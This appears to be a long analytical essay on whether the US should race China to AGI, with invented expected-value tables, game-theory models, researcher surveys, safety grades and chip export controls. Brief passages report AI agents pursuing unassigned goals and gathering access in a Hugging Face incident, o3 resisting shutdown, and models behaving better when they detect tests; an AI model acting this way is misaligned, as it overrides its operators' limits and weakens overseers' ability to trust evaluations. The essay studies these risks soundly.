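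OpenAI isn't the only company with this problem. METR has recorded dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Most people who doubted that AI agents would pursue goals nobody assigned them, and gather access along the way, should now doubt it less. The incident is much weaker evidence about whether a superintelligence would escape for good, since these agents often got in each other's way and people did stop them.

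### Models that recognise tests

The agents' constant reasoning about the scorer points to a wider problem with the tests developers rely on to find out whether a model is safe. A model that detects it is being tested may behave better than it would otherwise.

*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), by Joe Needham and colleagues, measured how well models can tell tests from real use, using 1,000 prompts and transcripts from both. Given one test and one real conversation, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the test as more test-like about 83 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for people. Later in 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research trained o3 not to act covertly against its instructions, and the rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent. But the trained model also mentioned more often that it might be in a test,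 and further experiments suggested that this awareness made it behave better. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear in real use.

These experiments make good test results weaker evidence than they seem, especially for newer models, which are probably better at telling when they are being tested. They don't show that the models were hiding a secret plan, since a model could behave better when watched for other reasons. Researchers can partly get round the weakness of these tests by reading a model's reasoning or examining its internal workings, as long as those remain readable.

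### What AI researchers expect

In the most frequently quoted survey, from 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts questioned 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. One version of the question asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), 1,321 people answered that version. Their median answer was 5 percent, but a minority gave very high numbers, which raised the mean to 16.2 percent.

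Only about one in seven of the roughly 20,000 researchers invited took part. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association of AI researchers, declined because he thought many questions took the existential threat for granted. If others declined for the same reason, the average would be too high. The question also doesn't distinguish misaligned AI from deliberate misuse, and publishing papers on AI doesn't make someone good at forecasting catastrophes.

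A larger survey seems to contradict this one, but it asked a different question. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) asked researchers in mid-2024 to name the one thing about AI that worried them most. Only 3 percent of answers concerned existential risk, and another 4 percent concerned alignment and control. Malicious use came first with about 11 percent. O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers tend to see AI as a "normal" technology. But somebody who thinks there is a 5 percent chance of extinction can still worry more about fraud or unemployment, which are much more likely. The survey had 4,260 usable responses, but the response rate was only 7.6 percent, so it has a selection problem too.

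Both surveys took place before AI did much of the research at leading laboratories. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel is more recent, but its forecasts cover any catastrophe that AI directly causes and would leave out a permanent loss of control that killed few people. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned wanted to slow or stop frontier development. That is an opinion about policy, which people with very different estimates of the risk can share.

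Some officials are worried too. *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* describes a 2026 survey by the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank. Most respondents expected AGI-like systems within a few years, and a sizable minority feared that AI would escape human control. The survey closed before the recent incidents with frontier models, as its lead author notes in IST's *Safety Takes a Back Seat*.

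Individual estimates vary even more. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists figures from less than 0.01 percent for Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, to 99.9 percent for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, with Yudkowsky at more than 95 percent. It gives 10 to 20 percent for Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, while *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* gives 50 percent for him. Nanda, whose experiment suggested a harmless explanation for o3's resistance to shutdown, still puts the risk of extinction at 10 percent or more, according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

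These figures are estimates, not measurements. Still, they make it hard to argue that disaster is nearly certain or that the risk is too small to plan for. A reader could reasonably put the risk anywhere from a few percent to several tens of percent.

### When does the builder matter?

Whether it matters who builds AGI depends on how hard alignment is. The figures below are invented, and give the chance that a builder loses control of its AGI for good:

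| How hard alignment is | Careful builder | Careless builder |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1% | 3% |
| Hard but possible | 5% | 40% |
| Almost impossible with current methods | 95% | 99% |

Who builds AGI matters most in the middle row. Yudkowsky and Soares think the world is in the bottom row, where a more careful builder would make almost no difference. Optimists such as Belrose and Pope would place it in the top row, so they should worry more about what the builder wants to do with its AGI.

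The risk also depends on how many projects build AGI. If three careful projects each had an independent 5 percent chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 14 percent. So if the United States won the race, that would protect the world from a careless Chinese project only if the Americans then stopped that project from finishing or had built defences against its AGI.

### Safety practice in America and China

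The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against dangerous AI, graded eight developers in its December 2025 AI Safety Index. Anthropic and OpenAI each got a C+ and Google DeepMind got a C. Two other American companies, xAI and Meta, got a D, as did the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu). Alibaba got a D−. On existential safety, which includes plans for keeping control of AGI, no company scored above a D.

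The best American laboratories received better grades than the Chinese ones, but the weakest American ones didn't. The grades are a year old and depend heavily on what companies publish, which favours those that write long safety documents. OpenAI shared the top grade, but later went weeks without noticing what its own agents were doing.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found a much larger gap in September 2025. When its testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model at the time complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. The testers' government is competing with China, but the difference is too large to dismiss as bias. However, the finding mostly concerns misuse, and how often a model complies with such requests doesn't show whether it has goals of its own.

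Chinese developers face rules that American ones don't. Since 2023, companies have had to submit many public chatbots for a security assessment and register them before release. Officials pay most attention to forbidden content, so the assessments probably do little to detect a misaligned AGI. But they already give Beijing a way to hold back a model. The second version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, published in September 2025, also lists loss of control as a risk.

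This evidence supports a modest preference for the most careful American companies over today's Chinese ones, but not a general rule that American AGI would be safe and Chinese AGI wouldn't. The competitive pressure described earlier could also quickly change either country's practice.

### Secrecy and open release

Outsiders know a good deal about the Hugging Face incident because OpenAI disclosed its part in it and let METR investigate. METR's investigators acknowledge knowing that a harsh report might discourage other companies from doing the same. A secret American or Chinese government project would probably not publish its failures, so its rivals might repeat them. Censorship makes this especially concerning in China, but an American project run like the Manhattan Project would have the same problem.

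A thief who copies a model's weights can run the model without the original developer's monitoring. The safest laboratory would guard its weights closely but be open about its failures, whereas a race encourages companies to be secretive about both.

Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their leading models, as some American companies do. Researchers anywhere can then examine the models for hidden flaws. But others can remove the safeguards, and the developer can't recall the copies if it discovers a problem. OpenAI expects that many other models, including open ones, will soon match the abilities of the models in the incident.

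Open release mainly increases the danger from many flawed systems, but an uncontrollable superintelligence might escape before anyone decided whether to release it. OpenAI never intended to release the model that led the attack on Hugging Face, and the incident began during internal work.

### An AI that obeys its owner

Laboratories in both countries try to make AI follow instructions more reliably. This should make loss of control less likely, but it also makes the AI more useful to an owner who wants to do harm. Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Leonard Dung argue in *Misalignment or Misuse? The AGI Alignment Tradeoff* (2025) that misaligned AGI and obedient AGI in the wrong hands could each cause a catastrophe, and that many current alignment methods plausibly increase the danger of misuse.

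A dictator couldn't safely put an AGI in charge of his police or missiles if it might disobey him. He could if his engineers solved that problem. The same holds for an American official planning a coup. The builder's character therefore matters more as alignment improves, because the AGI will more faithfully carry out whatever the builder wants.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think developers could in principle avoid the trade-off by aligning an AGI with something other than its owner's wishes, such as moral limits that it wouldn't break for anyone. But if those limits were slightly wrong and the AGI refused all orders to change them, it would be out of control in the sense that worries Yudkowsky and Soares. The owner could correct the limits if the AGI allowed it, but then they wouldn't protect anyone from the owner.

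They therefore put more hope in measures outside the AI's goals, including safeguards that are hard to bypass, ways to contain systems that might be misaligned, and above all good governance. A company's customers can't retrain its model, so built-in refusals can stop most of them from misusing it. A government with its own AGI project could order its engineers to remove the refusals, and only other people with the power to say no could stop it.

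## Which danger is greater once the odds are counted?

Most people in this debate think a rival's monopoly on AGI would be terrible, and so would AGI that nobody controls. They disagree about how the two compare and how much a country changes the odds of each by hurrying or slowing down.

### The main positions

The strongest supporters of racing treat a rival's monopoly as nearly as bad as extinction. One, quoted in *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, writes, "Winner takes all, and there is no pause button." If losing to China would end the free world for good, as Leopold Aschenbrenner fears, a considerable risk of losing control of AGI may be worth taking to prevent it.

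Others think uncontrolled AGI is so much worse than a rival's monopoly that fear of the rival can't justify the risk. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want a worldwide ban for this reason. The physicist Arthur Compton took a similar view of the chance that the first atomic test would destroy the atmosphere. Katzke and Futerman quote him as saying it was better to "accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity. The test still went ahead, so in practice even this position depended on how likely the catastrophe was.

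Rendall and colleagues find both dangers unacceptable and want governments to avoid the race that creates them. If the United States races, it could lose to China, provoke a war or lose control of superintelligence. They think loss of control could be far worse than the other two, but they put no numbers on these risks. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reach a similar conclusion from national self-interest alone.

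Another position doesn't depend on how fast AI develops. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter a rival's AI-enabled forces, rather than try to win the race or restrict progress. The aim is to avoid disaster whatever course AGI takes. This might protect a country against a rival's AGI, but it seems to offer less protection against a superintelligence that nobody controls.

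Leonard Dung is an author of two of these papers against racing and of a third, discussed below, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent papers would be.

### A calculation with invented numbers

Give a controlled victory by one's own country a value of 1, and a catastrophe from uncontrolled AGI a value of 0. A controlled victory by the rival is worth r. (In Armstrong and colleagues' model of careless competitors, r is 1 minus enmity.) If m is the chance of catastrophe and w is the chance that one's own country wins, the expected value is

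(1 − m) × (w + (1 − w) × r).

As an invented example, suppose racing means a 30 percent chance of catastrophe and a 90 percent chance of winning, while slowing down cuts those chances to 15 percent and 50 percent.

| Value of a rival's controlled victory (r) | Racing | Slowing down |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (as good as one's own) | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| 0.8 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 0.3 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
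| 0 (as bad as catastrophe) | 0.63 | 0.43 |
| −0.5 (worse than catastrophe) | 0.60 | 0.21 |

The two policies break even when r is about 0.58, and racing is better below that. Believing that misaligned AGI is worse than a Chinese monopoly implies only that r is above 0. To favour slowing down on these odds, someone would have to believe that a Chinese monopoly would preserve more than about 58% of the value that an American victory would save from catastrophe.

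The value of r depends heavily on how long the monopoly lasts and whose interests count. Suppose humanity has 10,000 years ahead of it and life under the rival is half as good as life after one's own victory. If the rival's rule lasts 100 years, r is 0.995, and slowing down is clearly better. If AI locks the rule in for all 10,000 years, r is 0.5, and racing is slightly better. A government that cares only about its own survival might set r near 0 in either case.

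### A careless rival, or one worse than extinction

The formula gives both countries the same chance of losing control. A country that considers itself more careful than its rival would use separate figures. If the rival is twice as likely to lose control, at 60 percent during a race and 30 percent otherwise, the break-even value of r rises from 0.58 to about 0.66.

The result changes more if the rival is reckless no matter what the other side does. Suppose it has a 60 percent chance of losing control even when the other side slows down. The total chance of catastrophe is then 33 percent if the other side races and 37.5 percent if it slows down, because slowing down lets the reckless country win more often. Someone who feared only misaligned AGI, and didn't care who ruled, should then prefer to race. With the other numbers unchanged, this holds whenever the rival's chance of losing control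 is above about 49 percent.

So someone who believes misaligned AGI is the greater danger can still have reason to race, if their own engineers, even when rushed, are much safer than the rival's would be without the rush. The evidence supports only a modest difference in safety practice between the best American companies and the Chinese ones, far smaller than this argument requires.

Some people would put r below zero because they think permanent tyranny is worse than extinction. At r = −1, slowing down is worth 0 in this example, the same as certain catastrophe, while racing is worth 0.56. Strangely, this view implies that if the rival is going to get AGI first, the country should hope the rival loses control of it. Few governments would admit to that, although the "Better dead than Red" reasoning that worries Rendall and colleagues comes close. Even someone who holds this view could prefer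 a halt that both sides keep, since it avoids both tyranny and extinction.

The choice also depends on how much slowing down would reduce the chance of winning. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* puts American computing power at ten times China's and growing. If, with a lead that large, slowing down cut the chance of winning only from 90 to 80 percent, slowing down would be better whenever r is above −0.5.

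### How much safety does slowing down buy?

The example assumes that slowing down halves the chance of catastrophe. Supporters of racing have a serious reason to doubt this, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe. Alignment researchers need powerful systems to study, because results from weak ones may not carry over. Powerful systems can also do alignment research themselves. Slowing AI might therefore slow safety work too. If slowing down cut the risk only from 30 to 25 percent, the break-even value of r would rise from 0.58 to about 0.84.

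Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer with a simple model from Joe Carlsmith. A developer is safe as long as the AI it has built stays below the level of capability it can handle safely. Tests can show that the developer is about to exceed that level, but this helps little unless it can then stop. Much of today's safety research consists of such tests, so a race, which makes stopping harder, makes that research less useful as well as scarcer.

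They also point out that if AI advances twice as fast, researchers have half as long to work with each generation of systems before the next one replaces it, so less safety work gets done at every level of capability. This argument is strong if the amount of work at each level matters. It is weaker if the decisive work needs a system that doesn't exist yet, although even then a race would tempt companies to use that system to build its successor.

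Some dangers need laws, treaties or new habits rather than better engineering. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list five kinds of catastrophe, each with the potential to kill at least 100 million people or do comparable harm:

- a takeover by misaligned AGI
- misuse of AGI that obeys its owner
- a war to stop a rival from getting AGI
- a series of disruptions that together bring societies down
- a gradual handover of power to AI systems that each do as they are told

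A technical solution to alignment removes only the first of the five dangers. To use invented figures again, if each had an independent 5 percent chance of happening, the chance of at least one would be about 23 percent. Solving alignment would lower it to about 19 percent.

But these risks don't all belong in m. If the rival misuses AGI that it controls, that harm is already part of r, so adding it to the chance of catastrophe counts it twice. The risks aren't fully independent either. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede that evidence against a takeover by misaligned AGI might make misuse more likely.

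### A simulation that favoured racing

In 2024 a blogger tried a fuller version of this calculation, using ranges instead of single numbers and drawing from them many thousands of times. To the blogger's own surprise, a race between the United States and China came out slightly better on average than a world in which the United States drops out, at 0.75 against 0.72. Extinction was worth 0. The average inputs were these:

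| Who builds transformative AI first | Chance of existential catastrophe | Value otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| The United States, in a race | 10% | 0.95 |
| China, in a race | 20% | 0.80 |
| China, after the United States drops out | 15% | 0.85 |
| A cautious international project | 2% | 1.00 |

These numbers assume that a future under Chinese leadership keeps at least 80 percent of the value of the best option, which is not a hawkish assumption. Racing comes out ahead because they also assume that a hurried American project is safer than an unhurried Chinese one. If the 15 percent in the third row were below about 11 percent, dropping out would be better.

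The simulation put China only one year behind and drew each country's date separately from a range covering decades. Those inputs imply that the United States won just over half the races. If it had won 90 percent of them, racing would have scored about 0.83. After a reader objected to the separate dates, the blogger linked them and reported that the results barely changed, which is surprising because a steady American lead should have strengthened the case for racing.

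The blogger also compared racing with an American campaign for an international project, assuming that China would build the AI if the campaign failed. The campaign was slightly worse than racing if it had a 10 percent chance of success, and better if it had a 20 percent chance. The two options were equal at about 12 percent.

Readers objected that very few people who want a pause propose to give up and let China finish alone; most would pause to negotiate, and many would start again if China refused. One reader thought the simulation assumed its conclusion by treating alignment as something that extra effort barely affects. Another saw false precision in so many guessed distributions. The blogger argued that guessing in numbers is better than not estimating at all, but personally put the chance of disaster at about 55 percent, far above the 10 percent in the first row.

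The simulation's most important gap, which the blogger admitted, is that the United States cannot offer to slow down if China does, and nothing the United States does affects China's willingness to slow down.

### Does the case for racing defeat itself?

Katzke and Futerman argue that the assumptions supporters of racing rely on make racing a bad idea. They accept, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and put their own survival first.

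If China knows that an American superintelligence could disarm it, the American project threatens its existence, and China has a reason to attack the project before it succeeds. China would lack that reason if it didn't understand what was at stake, but then it wouldn't be racing. The United States could try to keep the project secret, but the data centres would be too large to hide. China might also choose not to attack because it expected to win, but then the race would be close, and the United States would have no lead to use for safety work.

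If the project survives, its engineers have to control a system that can defeat any army. Losing control of it would threaten the state that built it as much as anyone else. Katzke and Futerman think loss of control is also more likely if AGI can give a state a decisive advantage. To gain one over rivals who are also building advanced AI, a system would probably have to improve extremely fast, which leaves little time to develop new methods of control. Even if the engineers succeed, the few people in charge could use the system against their own country's democracy.

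In the formula, a larger prize raises m and makes a state's own victory worth less than 1. Suppose that victory has a 20 percent chance of ending in a dictatorship at home as bad as the rival's rule. The break-even value of r then falls from 0.58 to about 0.52, so racing is the better choice over a slightly smaller range.

The argument works well against people who expect one country to win everything, but less well against those who expect AI to bring a gradual economic and military advantage. *China won't win the AI race* observes that this second belief, common among officials and investors, looks like "even more reason to race", although it also describes the numerical case for racing as sloppy and any such race as deeply regrettable. But people who don't expect a decisive advantage can't claim that losing would mean the end of the free world, so on their view both racing and coming second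 are less dangerous.

Katzke and Futerman also concede that a state may rationally race towards a disaster for everyone. In their example, the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, there is a 20 percent chance that China builds it instead. Because the United States regards Chinese dominance as no better than extinction, it goes ahead. A different view of Chinese dominance could change that decision. If China also had a 10 percent chance of losing control, holding back would be the better choice once Chinese dominance was valued above about 0.56, on a scale from 0 for extinction to 1 for the best outcome.

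### A dilemma or a lack of trust?

If the race is a prisoner's dilemma, each state does better by racing whatever the other does, so a promise to hold back is worth little without punishment for breaking it. In a trust dilemma, each state would rather hold back if the other does, and races only because it fears that the other will race.

Besides the payoff changes already described, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum raise the payoff of mutual restraint from 3 to 5, because cooperation would help states with safety research and lower the risk of war. This change turns the game into a trust dilemma. Katzke and Futerman make the gap between the payoffs of mutual restraint and a mutual race much wider.

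| Payoffs to one state | Both hold back | It races alone | It holds back alone | Both race | How likely the rival must be to hold back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 | No chance is high enough |
| Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 33% |
| Katzke and Futerman | 10 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 11% |

The last column follows from the others. If the rival holds back with probability p, on Katzke and Futerman's numbers restraint is worth 10p and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p). Restraint is better once p is above one in nine. This is why they think inspections could be far from perfect and still support an agreement. But the 10 is only an illustration, and their arguments justify the order of the payoffs much better than the size of the gaps between them.

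Even the ranking of the outcomes is open to doubt, because much of the danger in a race comes from haste. A state whose rival had stopped could proceed carefully and might hope for a safe monopoly. If it preferred that to mutual restraint, the prisoner's dilemma would return. Katzke and Futerman can answer that the rival would notice and would start again or attack. This is plausible if the project needs enormous data centres, but less so if better methods make small ones sufficient.

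The choice also depends on the payoffs to whoever makes it. Citizens may gain most from mutual restraint, while a leader who wants power gains most from a monopoly. Governments have accepted great danger before to deny a rival an advantage. John F. Kennedy put the chance that the Cuban missile crisis would escalate to nuclear war at between one in three and even, according to AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security*.

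Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American think tank, have also modelled the choice. Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, account for the returns that states earn on the way to AGI and for different beliefs about costs and dates. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, adds risks that build up over time, such as misuse and misalignment, and finds that they could create conditions for cooperation.

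### When would a state choose to pause?

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Edward Roussel and colleagues (Dung among them) work out how bad a catastrophe would have to be before pausing served a state's own interest. Two states each choose to race or pause. A safe victory is worth 1, and four variables describe the situation:

- The capability gap (Δ) is how far the leader is ahead.
- The winner's advantage (W) runs from 0 to 1. The loser of a safe race gets 1 − W, so at W = 1 it gets nothing.
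- The cost of uncontrolled superintelligence (C) is the harm to both states, measured against the value of a safe victory. It can be larger than 1.
- Technological uncertainty (σ) sets how much the outcome depends on something other than the gap.

Roussel and colleagues assume that a state that pauses takes full precautions, and that there is a 15 percent chance of catastrophe if a racing state wins. They draw that figure from the 2023 survey of AI researchers described earlier, in which between 38 and 51 percent gave at least a 10 percent chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. In an older survey, the estimated chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome was 31 percent. The 15 percent is a reasonable guess from such numbers, but the surveys were about AI in general, not about the difference between a race and a pause.

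The appendix gives the thresholds. Write s for the racer's safety level (0.85), P for the rival's chance of winning if both states make the same choice, and B for (1 − s) / σ, the boost from racing. If the rival pauses, a state should pause when

C ≥ (W / (1 − s)) × (1 − exp(−B)) × P − 1.

If the rival races, it should pause when

C ≥ (sW / (1 − s)) × (exp(B) − 1) × P − 1.

Consider two evenly matched states, with W at 1 and σ at 0.1. If its rival pauses, a state does better by pausing too when C is above about 1.6. If the rival races, C must be above about 8.9 for pausing to be the better choice. The second threshold is much higher because pausing alone does little to reduce the risk. When both states race, the chance of catastrophe is 15 percent. When one pauses, the other wins 82 percent of the time, and the chance of catastrophe falls only to about 12 percent.

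Roussel and colleagues name four strategic situations, which they call worlds. In "Preemption" both states race. In "Trust" either a mutual race or a mutual pause is stable, so the outcome depends on what each expects of the other. In "Subversion" the leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake it. In "Safe Harmony" both pause. Their formulas, with the same W and σ, place the borders at these values of C:

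| Leader's chance of winning if both choose alike | Preemption | Trust | Subversion | Safe Harmony |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | – | Above 8.9 |
| 73% | Below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | – | Above 4.3 |
| 88% | Below 1.4 | – | 1.4 to 3.6 | Above 3.6 |

A large lead makes the leader more willing to pause, since it will probably win anyway, but also makes the laggard harder to satisfy, because a mutual pause leaves it almost certain to lose.

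The cost C measures the same comparison as r on a different scale. When W is 1, r equals C / (1 + C). For evenly matched states, the C thresholds of 1.6 and 8.9 correspond to r values of about 0.61 and 0.90. An agreement can hold if each state thinks the other's safe victory is worth at least about 61 percent as much as its own, with catastrophe counted as zero. For a state to pause while its rival races, that figure must be at least about 90 percent. The model can't represent anyone who considers a rival's safe victory worse than catastrophe, because W can't exceed 1 and C can't be negative.

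Lower stakes make a pause easier. If W is 0.7 instead of 1, the thresholds for evenly matched states drop to about 0.8 and 5.9. More uncertainty has a similar effect, because speed then gives a state less of an advantage. With σ at 0.2, the thresholds drop to about 0.8 and 2.2.

Two features of the model make a pause look better than it is. The model assumes that a winner that has paused never causes a catastrophe, whereas a real pause would only buy time for research that might fail. If a pausing winner still had a 5 percent chance of losing control and racing gave the same boost as before, the first threshold for evenly matched states would rise from 1.6 to about 2.7. The paper describes σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible at all, but the two states' chances of winning always add up to 100 percent, so one of them always builds it, even under what the paper calls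 a moratorium. The race also ends with the first winner, although Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that the loser might still build its own system and add to the danger.

Roussel and colleagues think the world is still mostly in the competitive part of their map, but that governments and the public increasingly see uncontrolled AI as harmful. They cite the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause, which more than 30,000 people signed; the declaration by 28 countries at Bletchley Park later that year; President Biden's now defunct executive order on AI; and a poll in which 64 percent of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. This evidence shows that more people are worried about AI, but they may have become more worried about China too. The thresholds depend on how officials in Washington and Beijing would rank a catastrophe against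 a victory by the other country, and no public poll has measured this.

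## Do export controls make the dangerous outcomes less likely?

A state that fears losing the AI race can speed up its own developers or hold back its rival's. Since 2022 the United States has tried to hold back Chinese developers with export controls, legal limits on selling advanced chips, chip-making tools or AI technology abroad. If the controls work, the United States can keep its lead while hurrying less. But they might also convince Beijing that it is in a race and has to win it alone.

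### Why governments can control chips

Ideas are hard to keep in one country because researchers publish papers, change jobs and sometimes steal, but chips are physical objects that come from very few factories. Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all of them. Only the Dutch company ASML sells the extreme ultraviolet machines that TSMC uses to print the chips' finest features, and the Dutch government has never let it sell one to China. AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which feeds data to the processor quickly. Two South Korean companies and one American company make almost all of it.

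The United States also claims authority over advanced chips that foreign factories make with American technology, and practically every factory that makes advanced chips uses some. Japan and the Netherlands added their own controls on chip-making tools in 2023. A handful of governments can therefore block most sales, although the concentration of the industry also makes Taiwan more tempting to fight over.

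### How the American rules have changed

In October 2022 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began requiring licences to sell China the best AI chips and the equipment to make them. Nvidia responded with weaker chips that stayed just within the limits. A year later, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) tightened the limits to cover most of those chips, and Nvidia designed a still weaker one, the H20.

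President Biden's last major step was the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which would have created a worldwide licensing system for AI chips and restricted exports of the weights of some advanced models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the framework.

Trump's policy on chip exports changed several times. His administration stopped sales of the H20 to China in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later, as Becher describes in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. It later permitted the H200, which does about six times as many calculations per second as the H20. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), issued in January, officials would judge applications case by case instead of presuming a refusal.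 According to the text in the Federal Register, Nvidia could ship China no more than half as many of the chips as it shipped to American users, and buyers had to screen remote users. The chips passed through the United States so that the government could collect a 25 percent tariff, as Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) explains.

Few H200s reached China at first. In July 2026 the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that exports so far had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Beijing was also holding them up. In August it let in the first deliveries, for ByteDance and Tencent, but *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that most of each company's allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, had to stay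 outside the mainland. Sales then jumped to $2.4 billion in Nvidia's third quarter. In November Nvidia said it was no longer shipping the chips, although it still had American approval (Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026)).

The newest rule took effect on 19 November 2026 and deals mainly with chips outside China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, sets out the main changes:

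- An exporter needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters in China or another country under an American arms embargo.
- "Significant" means a total processing performance above 12 million. An Nvidia H100 scores almost 16,000 on this measure, so the limit is about 760 of them, which is small for an AI data centre.
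- Most sales of advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence, unless the customer is American.
- Most of Biden's framework is formally gone, including its control on model weights.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule, which is odd for a BIS rule. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that Kessler had been pressing his staff to approve H200 sales faster. How tight the controls are seems to depend a good deal on which officials in Washington have the most influence at the time.

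### How far behind is China?

China is much closer to the United States in models than in compute.

| Measure | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Lag of the best Chinese models | 7 months on average since 2023, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| Huawei's Horinger site against the world's largest AI data centre | About 7% of the capacity |
| Huawei's output of computing power against Nvidia's in 2026 | 4%, or much less |
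| China's total computing power against America's | About a tenth |

The first figure is a January 2026 estimate by the research group Epoch AI. It describes public models and predates much of the acceleration that METR found at Anthropic. If American progress is now twice as fast, seven months of progress today equal 14 months at the earlier pace. American laboratories also have stronger, unreleased models, so the real lag could be longer.

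Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of China's largest AI data centres. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that it has as much computing power as 81,000 H100s and draws 170 megawatts. That is about 2,100 watts for each H100's worth of computing, compared with roughly 1,300 for an H100 in Nvidia's own server. The 7 percent figure comes from Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026), which compares the site with SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of electricity, so it can tolerate inefficient chips, but it can't make enough of them.

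Estimates of Huawei's output vary widely, but Huawei is far behind Nvidia on both the 4 percent figure that Anthropic cites and a lower one based on work by Epoch AI. Epoch estimates that in 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei and gets nearly three times as much computing out of each gigabyte. If memory limits both companies, Nvidia's output is about 200 times Huawei's, which would put Huawei at half a percent. By 2028 Nvidia's advantage in memory falls to 11 times, but its advantage per gigabyte grows to nine times, so its output would still be about 100 times Huawei's.

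The compute behind leading models has grown about four- to fivefold a year, so a country with a tenth of the compute would be about a year and a half behind if nothing else mattered. Chinese models are only months behind, partly because copying is easier than discovering, and partly because a few companies can concentrate their chips on their best models.

Concentration may help less once AI does much of the research, because a country with ten times the compute can run ten times as many automated researchers and give them ten times as many experiments. The compute gap would then turn into a gap in models more directly than it has so far. Someone who expects AI research to be automated soon has a stronger reason to support chip controls than today's seven-month gap would suggest.

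### What a longer lead is worth

Export controls change each state's odds of getting AGI first. They don't by themselves make any state's AI safer, so whether they also reduce the risk of losing control of AGI depends on what the leading state does with its advantage.

The invented odds from the earlier calculation show how much this matters. Suppose a controlled Chinese victory is worth 0.3, a controlled American one 1 and a catastrophe 0. Suppose also that export controls raise the American chance of winning from 90 to 95 percent in a race, and from 50 to 80 percent if the United States slows down.

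| American policy | Chance of catastrophe | Value without controls | Value with controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 30% | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| Slow down | 15% | 0.55 | 0.73 |

Export controls make slowing down a better policy than racing, whereas racing is better without them. If the United States keeps racing after imposing controls, they help very little, and even that gain disappears if they provoke China enough to raise the chance of catastrophe from 30 to about 33 percent. If the United States uses its lead to slow down, the chance could rise from 15 to about 24 percent before the country was no better off than without controls. The case for controls is therefore much stronger for a government that intends to slow down than for one that only wants to win.

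Armstrong and colleagues' model suggests a similar weakness. In it, the leader's safety equals the gap between the two sides divided by enmity. If enmity is 0.5, widening the gap from 0.2 to 0.3 raises the leader's safety from 0.4 to 0.6. But if the controls also make the rival more hostile and enmity rises to 0.75, safety falls back to 0.4. Nobody can measure these quantities, but a policy that slows a rival and also makes it more hostile could easily leave the race as dangerous as before.

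### Have the controls helped Huawei?

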